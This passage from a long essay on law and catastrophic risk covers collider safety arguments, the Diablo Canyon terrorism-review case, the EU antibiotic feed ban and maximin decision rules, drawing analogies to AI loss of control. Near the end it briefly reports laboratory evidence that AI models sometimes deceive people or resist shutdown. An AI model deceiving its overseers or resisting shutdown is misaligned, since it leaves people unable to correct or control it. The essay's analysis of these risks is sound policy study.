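*X* is the disaster, *A* means the safety argument is sound, and ¬*A* means it is flawed. The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(*X*|¬*A*) is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

Suppose physicists put the risk that a collider will destroy the Earth at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the physicists' estimate. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800.

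| Stated risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |

Making the stated risk a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, achieves almost nothing. Checking the argument for mistakes would help much more.

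Flaws in scientific and engineering work are not rare. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) cites findings that as many as 1 in 100 life-science articles may contain errors serious enough to justify retraction, and that about 1 in 10 articles in two leading journals have faulty statistics. In 2007, one of the collider's magnet units broke apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews had also missed.

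The early papers on strangelets had errors too. Three CERN theorists concluded that it was safe to run the Brookhaven collider for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, showed that their figures ruled out only a likely disaster early in such a run, and were compatible with a high probability of destruction before the end. Wilczek and his colleagues had calculated, on one set of assumptions, that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and had called this a comfortable margin. With 6 billion people then alive, a risk at that limit meant an expected loss of 1.2 million lives. After Kent's criticism they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped offering an opinion on how much risk was acceptable. (These figures were upper limits, and the real risk could have been far smaller or zero.)

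The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody has a good way to estimate. An experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. The 2001 papers undid the assurance about black holes, but they did not make the collider dangerous. Johnson writes that the chance of a flawed assessment mostly determines the ceiling on the total risk, and suggests 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 as a gauge of that chance. This is correct as a ceiling, but the risk would reach it only if disaster were certain whenever a safety argument was flawed.

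If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls back to about 1.1 in a billion. The Hawking radiation and white dwarf arguments are different enough for this to count in CERN's favour, but physicists from the same small community checked both and may share mistakes that nobody has noticed.

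### Judging the assessors

Johnson does not think better arithmetic would help a judge. The American judge Richard Posner estimated in 2004 that the Brookhaven collider would cost society a net $100 million, valuing human extinction at $600 trillion and assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of it each year. Johnson modestly changed two of Posner's guesses and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

CERN gave judges no probability to use. Its chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. At a talk the following year, an audience member congratulated Ellis on avoiding the word "probability", because critics could multiply even a tiny one by the loss of the Earth. A rule that compares expected losses therefore gives experimenters a reason to withhold the probability that courts would need to apply it.

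Johnson would have judges assess how reliable the physicists' safety assurances are, without trying to settle the physics. Judges would ask how new the underlying theory is and how often experts in the field have had to withdraw earlier assurances. They would consider how many assumptions the safety argument makes, since a long and complicated argument leaves more room for error and wishful thinking. They would also ask whether colleagues could safely voice doubts and whether the assessors had a stake in the result. Lawyers could pursue these questions through internal documents and cross-examination, as they do in other cases.

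By these standards CERN did badly. All five members of its 2008 safety group were physicists from its own theory division. Mangano was one of them, and CERN had already approved a visiting post for Giddings when the two wrote their paper. Johnson remarks that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on such a panel to prove its product safe. In 2010 Ellis called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". The phrase would not have helped CERN in court, though he meant that the argument from cosmic rays always settled the matter.

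Johnson later added a test of consistency. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from the collider as negligible. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events, and that estimates are worthless if their assumptions may be wrong. She admitted she did not quite know how to reconcile the two views.

The obvious objection is that this method would let any critic stop research, since almost every frontier experiment relies on new theory, complicated reasoning and a small circle of experts who want it to go ahead. The Bundesverfassungsgericht feared that objectors could stop any project by inventing a warning to fit it, and thought that nuclear physics experiments would become impossible if every unrefuted theory counted as a reason for doubt. Johnson concedes that frivolous objectors could manipulate judges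 who halted everything they did not understand. *The Black Hole Case* answers that judges should be sceptical in proportion to the evidence of bias and error, and that if they refuse to examine that evidence, scientists alone will judge the risks they impose on everyone else.

That answer does not fully meet the objection. The method gave a poor preliminary mark to a collider that nearly all physicists consider safe, and it might give the same mark to a dangerous one. The method also penalises openness, since a field that publishes and corrects its mistakes has a worse record than one that never checks for them. Johnson took no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

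The method justifies demanding better evidence more convincingly than it justifies banning an experiment. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to debate its safety well in advance, after everyone had agreed how much risk was acceptable. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one team assess the danger objectively while another tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Plaga suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps. None of these measures would have given a critic a veto. The German complainant's request was harder to satisfy. She wanted the limit on the collider's energy to last until somebody had disproved her warning empirically, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done that without running the collider.

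## The Diablo Canyon fuel store: environmental review of risks without a probability

The environmental review statute in the Hawaii collider suit was the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions in advance. In 2006 a federal appeals court had to decide whether an agency could leave out the danger of a terrorist attack on a store of used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California because nobody could quantify it.

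### Disclosure before a decision

Before an agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, a detailed report on the effects and the alternatives. Licensing a private project can count as such an action. If the agency doubts that the effects will be significant, it can start with a shorter environmental assessment. If the assessment finds no significant effects, the review ends.

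The act governs how agencies decide but leaves the decision to them. The Supreme Court said in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The act would allow an agency to build a dam after disclosing that it might burst and flood a town. Tsuda points out in *Administrative Bulkheads* that disclosure still has political effects, because people who learn of a risk can organise against the project.

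According to Tsuda, judges have mostly treated significance as a rough expected loss, summed over all possible effects. An agency cannot calculate that loss when nobody knows the probability. When agencies had estimates, judges accepted very low probabilities as grounds for limiting review. In 1983 a court let the Department of Transportation skip a full impact statement for a rule on moving radioactive material by road. The department had estimated that a catastrophic accident in a city would happen once in 300 million years. In 2004 another court let the Navy disregard the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon at a missile base, whose probability the Navy put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

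### The worst-case rule and its repeal

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees the act, issued a rule for such cases in 1978. An agency that lacked information essential to its choice had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency could not obtain it, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis, with "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence". The rule was much weaker than maximin, because an agency that had described the worst outcome could still risk it.

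In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied the rule to a deepwater port planned at Galveston, Texas. The government thought a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay was too unlikely to include in the review. The court answered that the rule already dealt with unlikely events by requiring the agency to say how unlikely they were, so the agency could give such a harm less weight but could not leave it out.

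Later that year the Council proposed guidance that would have confined worst-case analysis to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting of the original regulations, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* that this would defeat the purpose of the analysis. If a reactor had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, Yost wrote, nobody in their right mind would build it, so the analysis was needed precisely where disaster was improbable. The requirement also seemed to impose little burden. Fewer than 500 projects a year needed an impact statement, and courts had published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis in four years.

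The Council withdrew the guidance, but in 1986 it repealed the worst-case rule. It explained in the Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, that worst-case analysis could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". The year before, it had complained that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'". This criticism is fair, because the 1978 rule set no limit on how far to extend a scenario. Someone who has imagined the supertanker losing its cargo can add a fire, and then a hurricane that spreads the fire to the city.

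Under the new rule, an agency that could not obtain information had to say what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted methods. Catastrophes counted as reasonably foreseeable "even if their probability of occurrence is low". But the analysis had to be supported by "credible scientific evidence", not based on "pure conjecture", and within the "rule of reason", a judicial doctrine that excuses agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

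In practice, scientific credibility worked as a threshold, because a catastrophe that nobody could analyse credibly was not "reasonably foreseeable" under the rule and was excluded from the review. The Council denied that it was a threshold and called it a standard for the evidence an agency used once it found that information was missing. Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, welcomed the change as a move to a "probability threshold", though the rule set no minimum probability. As in the German collider case, a very unlikely harm could still count if someone gave a credible account of it.

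The strongest objection to the new rule is that it rewards agencies for knowing little. The 1986 rule let them discuss less when there was less evidence of a danger, whereas the 1978 rule had required them to consider the worst case even when they knew little about it. One member of the public suggested that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because they did not want to admit what their favoured projects might do. The Council replied in the Federal Register that the new rule would offer them no "escape route". Agencies still had to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant, and to report responsible scientific views that conflicted with their own.

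Those safeguards help when more research would reveal the danger, as with fish near a power station's water intake, but they do little about a harm that nobody can safely test for, such as a full loss of control over an AI system. The Council might have answered both sides best by keeping the worst-case duty and limiting how many improbable steps a scenario could contain, but it did not try that.

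In *Methow Valley*, the Supreme Court held that the duty to prepare a worst-case analysis had ended with the repeal of the old rule, and it upheld the Council's new rule. The Forest Service had permitted a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis of the harm to a herd of mule deer because it thought the repealed rule had only written down what the act already required.

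### The regulator's four reasons

Pacific Gas & Electric applied in December 2001 to build the fuel store at Diablo Canyon. The plant's two reactors were running out of room for used fuel and could not operate beyond 2006 without more storage. The company planned to seal the fuel in welded steel canisters, put these inside concrete casks and place up to 140 casks on concrete pads.

The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, with the Sierra Club and an individual citizen, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the store. The NRC refused. It argued that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that any analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk, that the law no longer required worst-case analysis, and that security secrets should not be discussed in a public review. Its 26-page environmental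 assessment found that the store would have no significant effects.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four arguments.

The judges said that the NRC had missed the point by relying on the lack of a probability. They said it could work out how attackers might strike, what weapons they might use, where the store was vulnerable and how much radioactive material might escape, all without knowing how likely an attack was. In 1983 the NRC had recommended much the same approach for earthquakes and sabotage, where data were scarce, suggesting scenarios based on expert judgement and accepting qualitative ones. The judges found nothing in the act that let an agency leave a consequence out of its review "by labeling the risk as 'unquantifiable'". They cited a dissent from a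 1989 case in which the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, had let the NRC leave out sabotage because no available method could measure the risk.

The Ninth Circuit still needed some idea of how likely an attack was, because an agency has to study a risk only if it is "not insignificant", and it inferred this from the NRC's own conduct. Since 1977 the NRC had made nuclear plants prepare for a hypothetical attack, specifying the attackers' number, training and weapons. After 11 September 2001 it began a "top to bottom" review of security. The judges found it hard to reconcile this work with the NRC's claim that attacks were, as a matter of law, too remote and speculative to consider.

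The Department of Justice reasonably replied to the Supreme Court, in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, that guarding against a very improbable event does not make it more probable. Tsuda adds that effective security should make an attack less likely. Both are right about likelihood, but the NRC's precautions are much better evidence that it could usefully analyse an attack than that an attack was likely, since it was already doing such analysis. Similarly, a frontier AI developer that tests its models for signs of loss of control would find it hard to argue that the scenario is too vague to study. The drawback is that an agency or company could avoid this argument by taking fewer precautions.

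The court also argued, less convincingly, that the risk could be quantified. It cited the national terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorist threats, but neither gives the chance of an attack on a particular fuel store.

The judges agreed with the NRC that the law no longer required worst-case analysis. But they reasoned that Mothers for Peace had asked for the range of effects an attack was likely to have, rather than the most extreme effect imaginable, and that an improbable event is not necessarily a worst case. On secrecy, the Supreme Court had held in 1981 that the Navy must carry out environmental reviews even when it could not publish them. The NRC could therefore keep sensitive parts of the study confidential, but it still had to carry out the study.

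The court sent the case back without saying what the NRC had to conclude.

### Is a licence the cause of an attack?

Courts disagreed about the remoteness argument. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the NRC did not have to study neighbours' fear of another accident before allowing a reactor at Three Mile Island to restart. The National Environmental Policy Act covered an effect only if it had a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The Court compared this requirement to proximate cause in negligence.

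The Ninth Circuit thought that test applied only to the link between a physical change and its effects on people. The Diablo Canyon dispute was about an earlier link, between the licence and the physical change, so the judges asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative". They took this wording from the court's 1988 decision that the Air Force did not have to study nuclear war before building a radio network designed to survive one. The court had also said in 1988 that describing the effects of nuclear war would serve no useful purpose because everyone knew it would be catastrophic, and by that reasoning an agency could also leave human extinction out of its review.

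Three years after the Diablo Canyon ruling, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an attack from the air before renewing the Oyster Creek nuclear plant's licence for 20 years. *Circuit-Splitting the Atom* (Lighty, 2014) explains that, in the court's view, the renewal could lead to this harm only if a criminal attacked and every government agency responsible for preventing attacks failed. The court found this chain "too attenuated" to require review.

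The Department of Justice had similarly argued that buying a valuable watch does not cause its theft. On this view, a probability of attack would not have helped Mothers for Peace. Even if everyone agreed that the store had a 10% chance of being attacked, the licence would not be the legal cause of the harm, so the NRC could ignore it.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* criticises the Third Circuit for borrowing the wrong idea, proximate cause, from negligence law. Courts use proximate cause to decide who should pay for harm that has already happened. Officials are supposed to learn from environmental review what might happen if they go ahead, including what other people might foreseeably do. This argument is persuasive as policy, but the Supreme Court had repeated its causation test in 2004 without the limit that the Ninth Circuit put on it, and the Ninth Circuit never explained why it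 could depart from that decision. The Third Circuit also relied on a narrower ground, that the NRC had already considered sabotage in a general impact statement covering all plants.

The Third Circuit's reasoning would apply less well to loss of control of an AI system than to terrorism, because a system that acted against its developer's intentions would be part of the project under review, not an outside criminal.

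### Later reviews

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Diablo Canyon case in 2007, and federal agencies responded to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in different ways. Within seven weeks of losing a similar case in that court over a biological laboratory, the Department of Energy told staff to discuss sabotage and terrorism in environmental reviews nationwide, which it had often done voluntarily before. The NRC changed its practice only in the Ninth Circuit's territory. Lighty, then an NRC lawyer, wrote in 2014 that this territory contained 8 of the 114 major facilities the NRC licensed.

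The NRC eventually carried out the analysis that Mothers for Peace had won for Diablo Canyon, but withheld all of it from the public, including the group itself. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2011.

The duty was easy to satisfy in other cases too. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had to consider a terrorist attack on an office complex planned for the San Diego waterfront, but found the Navy's existing discussion of its standard security measures sufficient. In the same year, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted an NRC study of what would happen if the country never built a permanent store for nuclear waste, although the study gave no probability of that failure. An agency therefore had to study a danger even if it could not estimate the probability, and opponents could not defeat the study merely because it lacked that estimate.

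### What remains of the duty

Congress amended the act in June 2023 to say that agencies must cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects. It did not add the 1986 provision that defines those words to include improbable catastrophes.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to interfere less and give agencies "substantial deference". The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The court held that the agency approving the line did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

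The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal of these regulations final on 8 January 2026. President Carter had authorised them by executive order in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council reasoned that it had no power to keep binding rules without the order, and the roughly 108,000 comments it received did not change its position.

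The act still requires agencies to prepare an impact statement for major actions with significant effects, use reliable data and consider feasible alternatives. If an agency does not know whether a project's effects will be significant, it must write at least an environmental assessment, unless it has exempted that type of project. Each agency now follows its own procedures, for which the Council on Environmental Quality has issued a template. But no government-wide regulation now requires agencies to evaluate unlikely catastrophes.

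The Diablo Canyon ruling remains a precedent in the western states. The court relied on the act when it ruled on unquantifiable risks, so the removal of the regulations does not directly undo that part of the ruling. An agency might still lose there if it refused as a rule to consider risks without a probability, but its decision would now be hard to challenge if it gave a few plausible reasons for ignoring a particular risk.

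The act would seldom apply to AI development. No federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model, so most training involves no federal decision to review. A federal permit for a data centre might need a review, but after *Seven County* the agency could probably treat any models later trained there as a separate matter.

### Scale instead of probability

Tsuda argued in 2021 that the act already requires more attention to catastrophic risks than agencies and courts give them. Tsuda distrusted official forecasts, citing a study of 225 impact statements from the 1970s whose population projections were wrong by more than 50% on average. Tsuda therefore argued that agencies should not decide which catastrophes to study by estimating how likely they are.

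Tsuda would have agencies look first at how far the damage could spread. Under this "bulkhead rule", named after the watertight walls that stop one leak from flooding a whole ship, any plausible harm to natural systems beyond the local area would automatically be reviewed. The agency would have to presume that the harm was significant and prepare a full impact statement, unless it could rebut the presumption with a rational explanation. The rule would cover warming the atmosphere but not felling trees to clear a building site, which is a local harm.

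The argument from the act relies on its instruction that agencies "recognize the worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems". Tsuda also draws on negligence law, which expects more care from people whose carelessness could kill many at once. Tsuda argues that if courts borrow proximate cause from negligence law, they should also make responsibility grow with the size of the possible harm.

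Tsuda concedes that neither the act nor the regulations expressly stated such a rule. The instruction about worldwide problems also gives it less support than it seems to, because the rest of the sentence is about international cooperation. Tsuda also relied on the Council's definition of significance, which is no longer in force, like the other regulations. After *Seven County*, courts are unlikely to create a demanding new presumption on their own, so the rule would probably need legislation.

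As a policy, the bulkhead rule has an advantage over both earlier rules because an agency could begin a study without a probability and would not have to search for the worst imaginable outcome. Tsuda admits that the extra work and public alarm would lead agencies to abandon some useful projects. The rule would not have helped Mothers for Peace, though, because it excludes harm from the intervening acts of third parties.

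Tsuda hopes agencies would respond by choosing smaller projects, whose failures they could survive and learn from. An agency can build several small dams in place of one large one. A project such as an advanced AI model would be harder to shrink, because people can copy even a single model and run it anywhere.

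## Antibiotics in animal feed: the precautionary principle and worst-case rules

The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to study a danger but not to prevent it. European law lets public authorities ban a product before anyone has proved that it does harm. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, used this power to ban four antibiotics from animal feed. It banned one of them, virginiamycin, even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk from it in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm.

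The Council relied on the precautionary principle. Garnett and Parsons (2017) describe it in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* as a basis for political action against potentially severe or irreversible harm when scientific uncertainty prevents a full analysis of the risks or of the costs and benefits. The principle began in environmental law and spread to public health and consumer safety.

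Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued to overturn the ban. In *Pfizer v Council* (Case T-13/99, 2002), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, ruled for the Council and explained how much evidence a precautionary measure requires.

### A ban against scientific advice

Farmers had for many years added low doses of antibiotics to feed so that animals would reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. According to the court's summary, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), many scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass that resistance to people, notably through food. Doctors would then lose drugs they needed against dangerous infections. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization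 and other bodies recommended ending the practice, either at once or gradually.

Denmark banned virginiamycin before the EU did. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the Danish Veterinary Laboratory had warned of resistance to all streptogramins, the family of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin. Danish doctors did not yet treat patients with streptogramins, so the laboratory saw no acute threat, but it worried that doctors might need them later and find that they no longer worked.

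The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion, and in July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin in feed was not "an immediate risk to public health in Denmark". It added that a full risk assessment required quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. About a week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence that such transfer happens. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the Council banned virginiamycin anyway.

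Pfizer and Alpharma, which made another banned antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, first asked the court to suspend the ban until it had decided the case. The court's president refused in 1999 because, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, increased resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences for public health.

### More than conjecture, less than proof

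At the full hearing the companies argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons. The court agreed that a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified, but it rejected the companies' account of the facts. It held that the authorities do not need conclusive evidence that the danger is real or of how serious it is, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion.

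The court held that scientists should assess how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and that politicians should then decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. Politicians weigh factors including whether the harm would be reversible and whether it might appear only after a delay. They are not allowed to require zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never hurt anyone.

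This does not require a probability. The advisory committee had declined to make a full assessment without quantitative evidence, but the court did not treat that as a reason to wait. If scientists cannot complete an assessment in the time available, officials may act on what is known. The judges said that officials would otherwise have to wait for the harm that the precautionary principle exists to prevent.

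The Council did have evidence linking antibiotics in feed to resistance in humans. The court cited three studies, and scientists had observed antibiotic resistance around the world, but they did not know how much of it came from farms. Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark were still treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that failed, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The judges answered that resistance is virtually irreversible, that doctors need a choice of antibiotics, and that the risk to patients with weak immune systems was a good reason for caution.

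The court was stricter about how the Council used the science. An authority that rejects its advisers' opinion must explain why, with reasoning "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion", and must have examined all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially. By that standard, the committee's one-line dismissal of the rat study did not count as an opinion, because it gave no reasons and had not gone through the committee's own procedure. The Council should normally have asked for a proper opinion, but the judges excused it because the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had already given it enough information to assess the study.

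Alpharma's case went further. The committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the court let the Council rely on what was known about related antibiotics and ban those that doctors also used on people. A regulator can therefore restrict a whole class of products without a separate study of each one. That would be useful for regulating AI models, since a new model often replaces the last one before researchers have finished studying it.

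Segnana defends the court's approach by arguing that scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. The judges had made a similar point: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The argument is right about how much risk is acceptable, but less convincing about whether a risk exists, which was part of the disagreement between the Council and the committee. The court said it would not choose between the rival scientific views and would intervene only if the Council had made a manifest error. So a company that wants to overturn a precaution has to do much more than produce respectable scientists who think it unnecessary.

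The ban could also have created dangers. The additives were said to prevent certain animal diseases, so farmers without them might have needed more antibiotics to treat sick animals. An inquiry that considered only the dangers of the product would miss this risk. The court did consider whether the ban was proportionate, but there too it gave the Council wide discretion.

For loss of control over AI, the closest equivalent to the rat study is the laboratory evidence that models sometimes deceive people or resist shutdown. In both cases, an experiment shows one step in a process that nobody has measured from end to end. A developer challenging its duties under the EU's AI Act could argue that resistant bacteria were already infecting patients, whereas no AI system has permanently escaped human control. A court might accept that distinction if the measure were a ban justified only by the risk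 of extinction. It would probably not accept it for milder rules, because limited versions of the same failure already happen and the judges would look only for manifest errors.

### Permission and duty

In *Pfizer*, the court held that the Council was allowed to ban virginiamycin, not that it was required to. People who invoke the precautionary principle often conflate these two claims, and the best-known versions of the principle differ on whether it permits or requires action.

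Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under it, governments should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. A government can still comply if it does nothing for another reason, such as a measure costing too much. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls weak versions of the precautionary principle like this one quite sensible.

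The European Commission's communication of February 2000 also mainly permits precautionary action rather than requires it. Under it, officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that identifies a possible danger, and the decision whether to act is political. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, open to revision as evidence arrives, and chosen after looking at the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Times Higher Education notes that *Pfizer* largely reaffirmed these principles.

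In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin called for a duty to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Their statement put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. If a threat of harm is enough to require precautions, the principle rules out feed antibiotics, which may breed resistance, but also rules out banning them, since a ban may leave more animals ill.

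EU law can also make precaution a duty, at least where a product needs approval before sale. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion, so it can count against a decision to permit a product as well as support a decision to forbid one.

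| Version | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | A threat of harm | Authorities should act |
| Commission communication, 2000 | A scientific evaluation that finds a possible danger | Authorities may act proportionately |
| *Pfizer*, 2002 | A suspicion that scientific data support | Authorities may act |
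| Paraquat, 2007 | Solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety | Authorities may have to refuse approval |

The German constitutional court's sliding scale in the collider case also imposed a duty, but it left the government to judge the science. Most AI models need no approval before release, so there is usually no decision for a court to annul. Someone who thinks a model might escape control can cite *Pfizer* to argue for a new law, but cannot use it to force the law's adoption.

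None of these versions tells an authority that may act whether it should. For that it needs a decision rule.

### Special rules for catastrophe

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two such rules. Under one, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for an option. An AI developer can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Delaying publication therefore gives it time to learn more while it can still withdraw the model.

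The other rule, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle, calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein supported it because people tend to underestimate the expected loss from very large disasters, and because sometimes the probabilities are unknown and nobody can calculate that loss. How far the precautions should go depends on the case. The most extreme approach is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

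Suppose a regulator must permit or restrict a new technology that may turn out to be harmless, moderately harmful or catastrophic. Restriction still allows some use and reduces the harm from a catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Harmless | Moderate harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 10 | −5 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 2 | 0 | −20 |

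Restricting is the maximin choice because its worst result is −20, while the worst result of permitting is −1,000. It would still be the maximin choice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

A regulator who maximises expected value needs a probability. Setting the moderate case aside, permitting is better by 8 if the technology is harmless and worse by 980 if it is catastrophic. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, restriction is better when

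980 × *p* > 8 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 8/988, or about 0.8%. If experts agree that the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 5%, that settles the matter without a precise figure. If they agree only that it lies between 0.01% and 10%, it does not.

The two rules also respond differently to benefits. If the technology would be worth $10 trillion instead of $10 billion should it prove harmless, maximin would still favour restriction, because it depends only on the worst outcomes. Expected value would favour restriction only if the probability of catastrophe were above about 91%.

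### When little is lost by caution

Maximin's best-known defender, the philosopher John Rawls, recommended it only for some choices. Sunstein explains that Rawls thought it reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternative might bring. Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, few people would risk being shot for an extra $50.

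Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops fit the conditions, and Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples. That should worry anyone applying the argument to AI, because both seemed reasonable examples at the time.

The condition about caring little for gains matters most. A society hardly needs a theory to justify spending a dollar to remove an unknown chance of disaster, but actual precautions require much larger sacrifices. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst case for AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that doing the same for pandemics might mean staying at home day after day.

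Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. In their example, one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster, while the other is certain to turn out badly. Sunstein rejects this as an argument against maximin under Knightian uncertainty, because the example includes probabilities that the regulator is supposed to lack. The objection does hold when the uncertainty is bounded. If everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still ignore how small that chance is.

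A better objection concerns a society's whole budget. A society might face ten possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and ten lesser but serious hazards, some of them 90% likely, all expensive to prevent. Maximin would have the society spend on the catastrophes first, and the money might run out before it dealt with any of the near-certain harms.

Sunstein concludes that a regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much would have to be given up to avoid it. Both questions can have rough answers even when the probabilities are unknown. If permitting a technology could bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million, a regulator following maximin would ban it, but few people would think the $10 million worth worrying about. Maximin looks much better if the worst case is extinction and the precaution is a few weeks of testing.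 Experiments on how people choose to distribute income offer some indirect support for using maximin in some cases and not others. Most participants preferred to maximise the average income as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

### When restriction may also end in catastrophe

Even this moderate defence assumes that only one option has a terrible worst case. If the technology might also prevent a disaster, such as a pandemic that only AI-designed drugs could stop, the payoff table needs another column for that possibility.

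| Decision | Harmless | Moderate harm | Catastrophe it causes | Catastrophe it would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 10 | −5 | −1,000 | 10 |
| Restrict | 2 | 0 | −20 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, and maximin cannot choose between them. If someone revises the pandemic's cost to −1,001, the rule favours permission, and at −999 it favours restriction. A difference of $1 billion in two wild guesses would settle the policy. (The usual tie-breaker, comparing the next-worst outcomes, favours permission here, since −5 is better than −20.)

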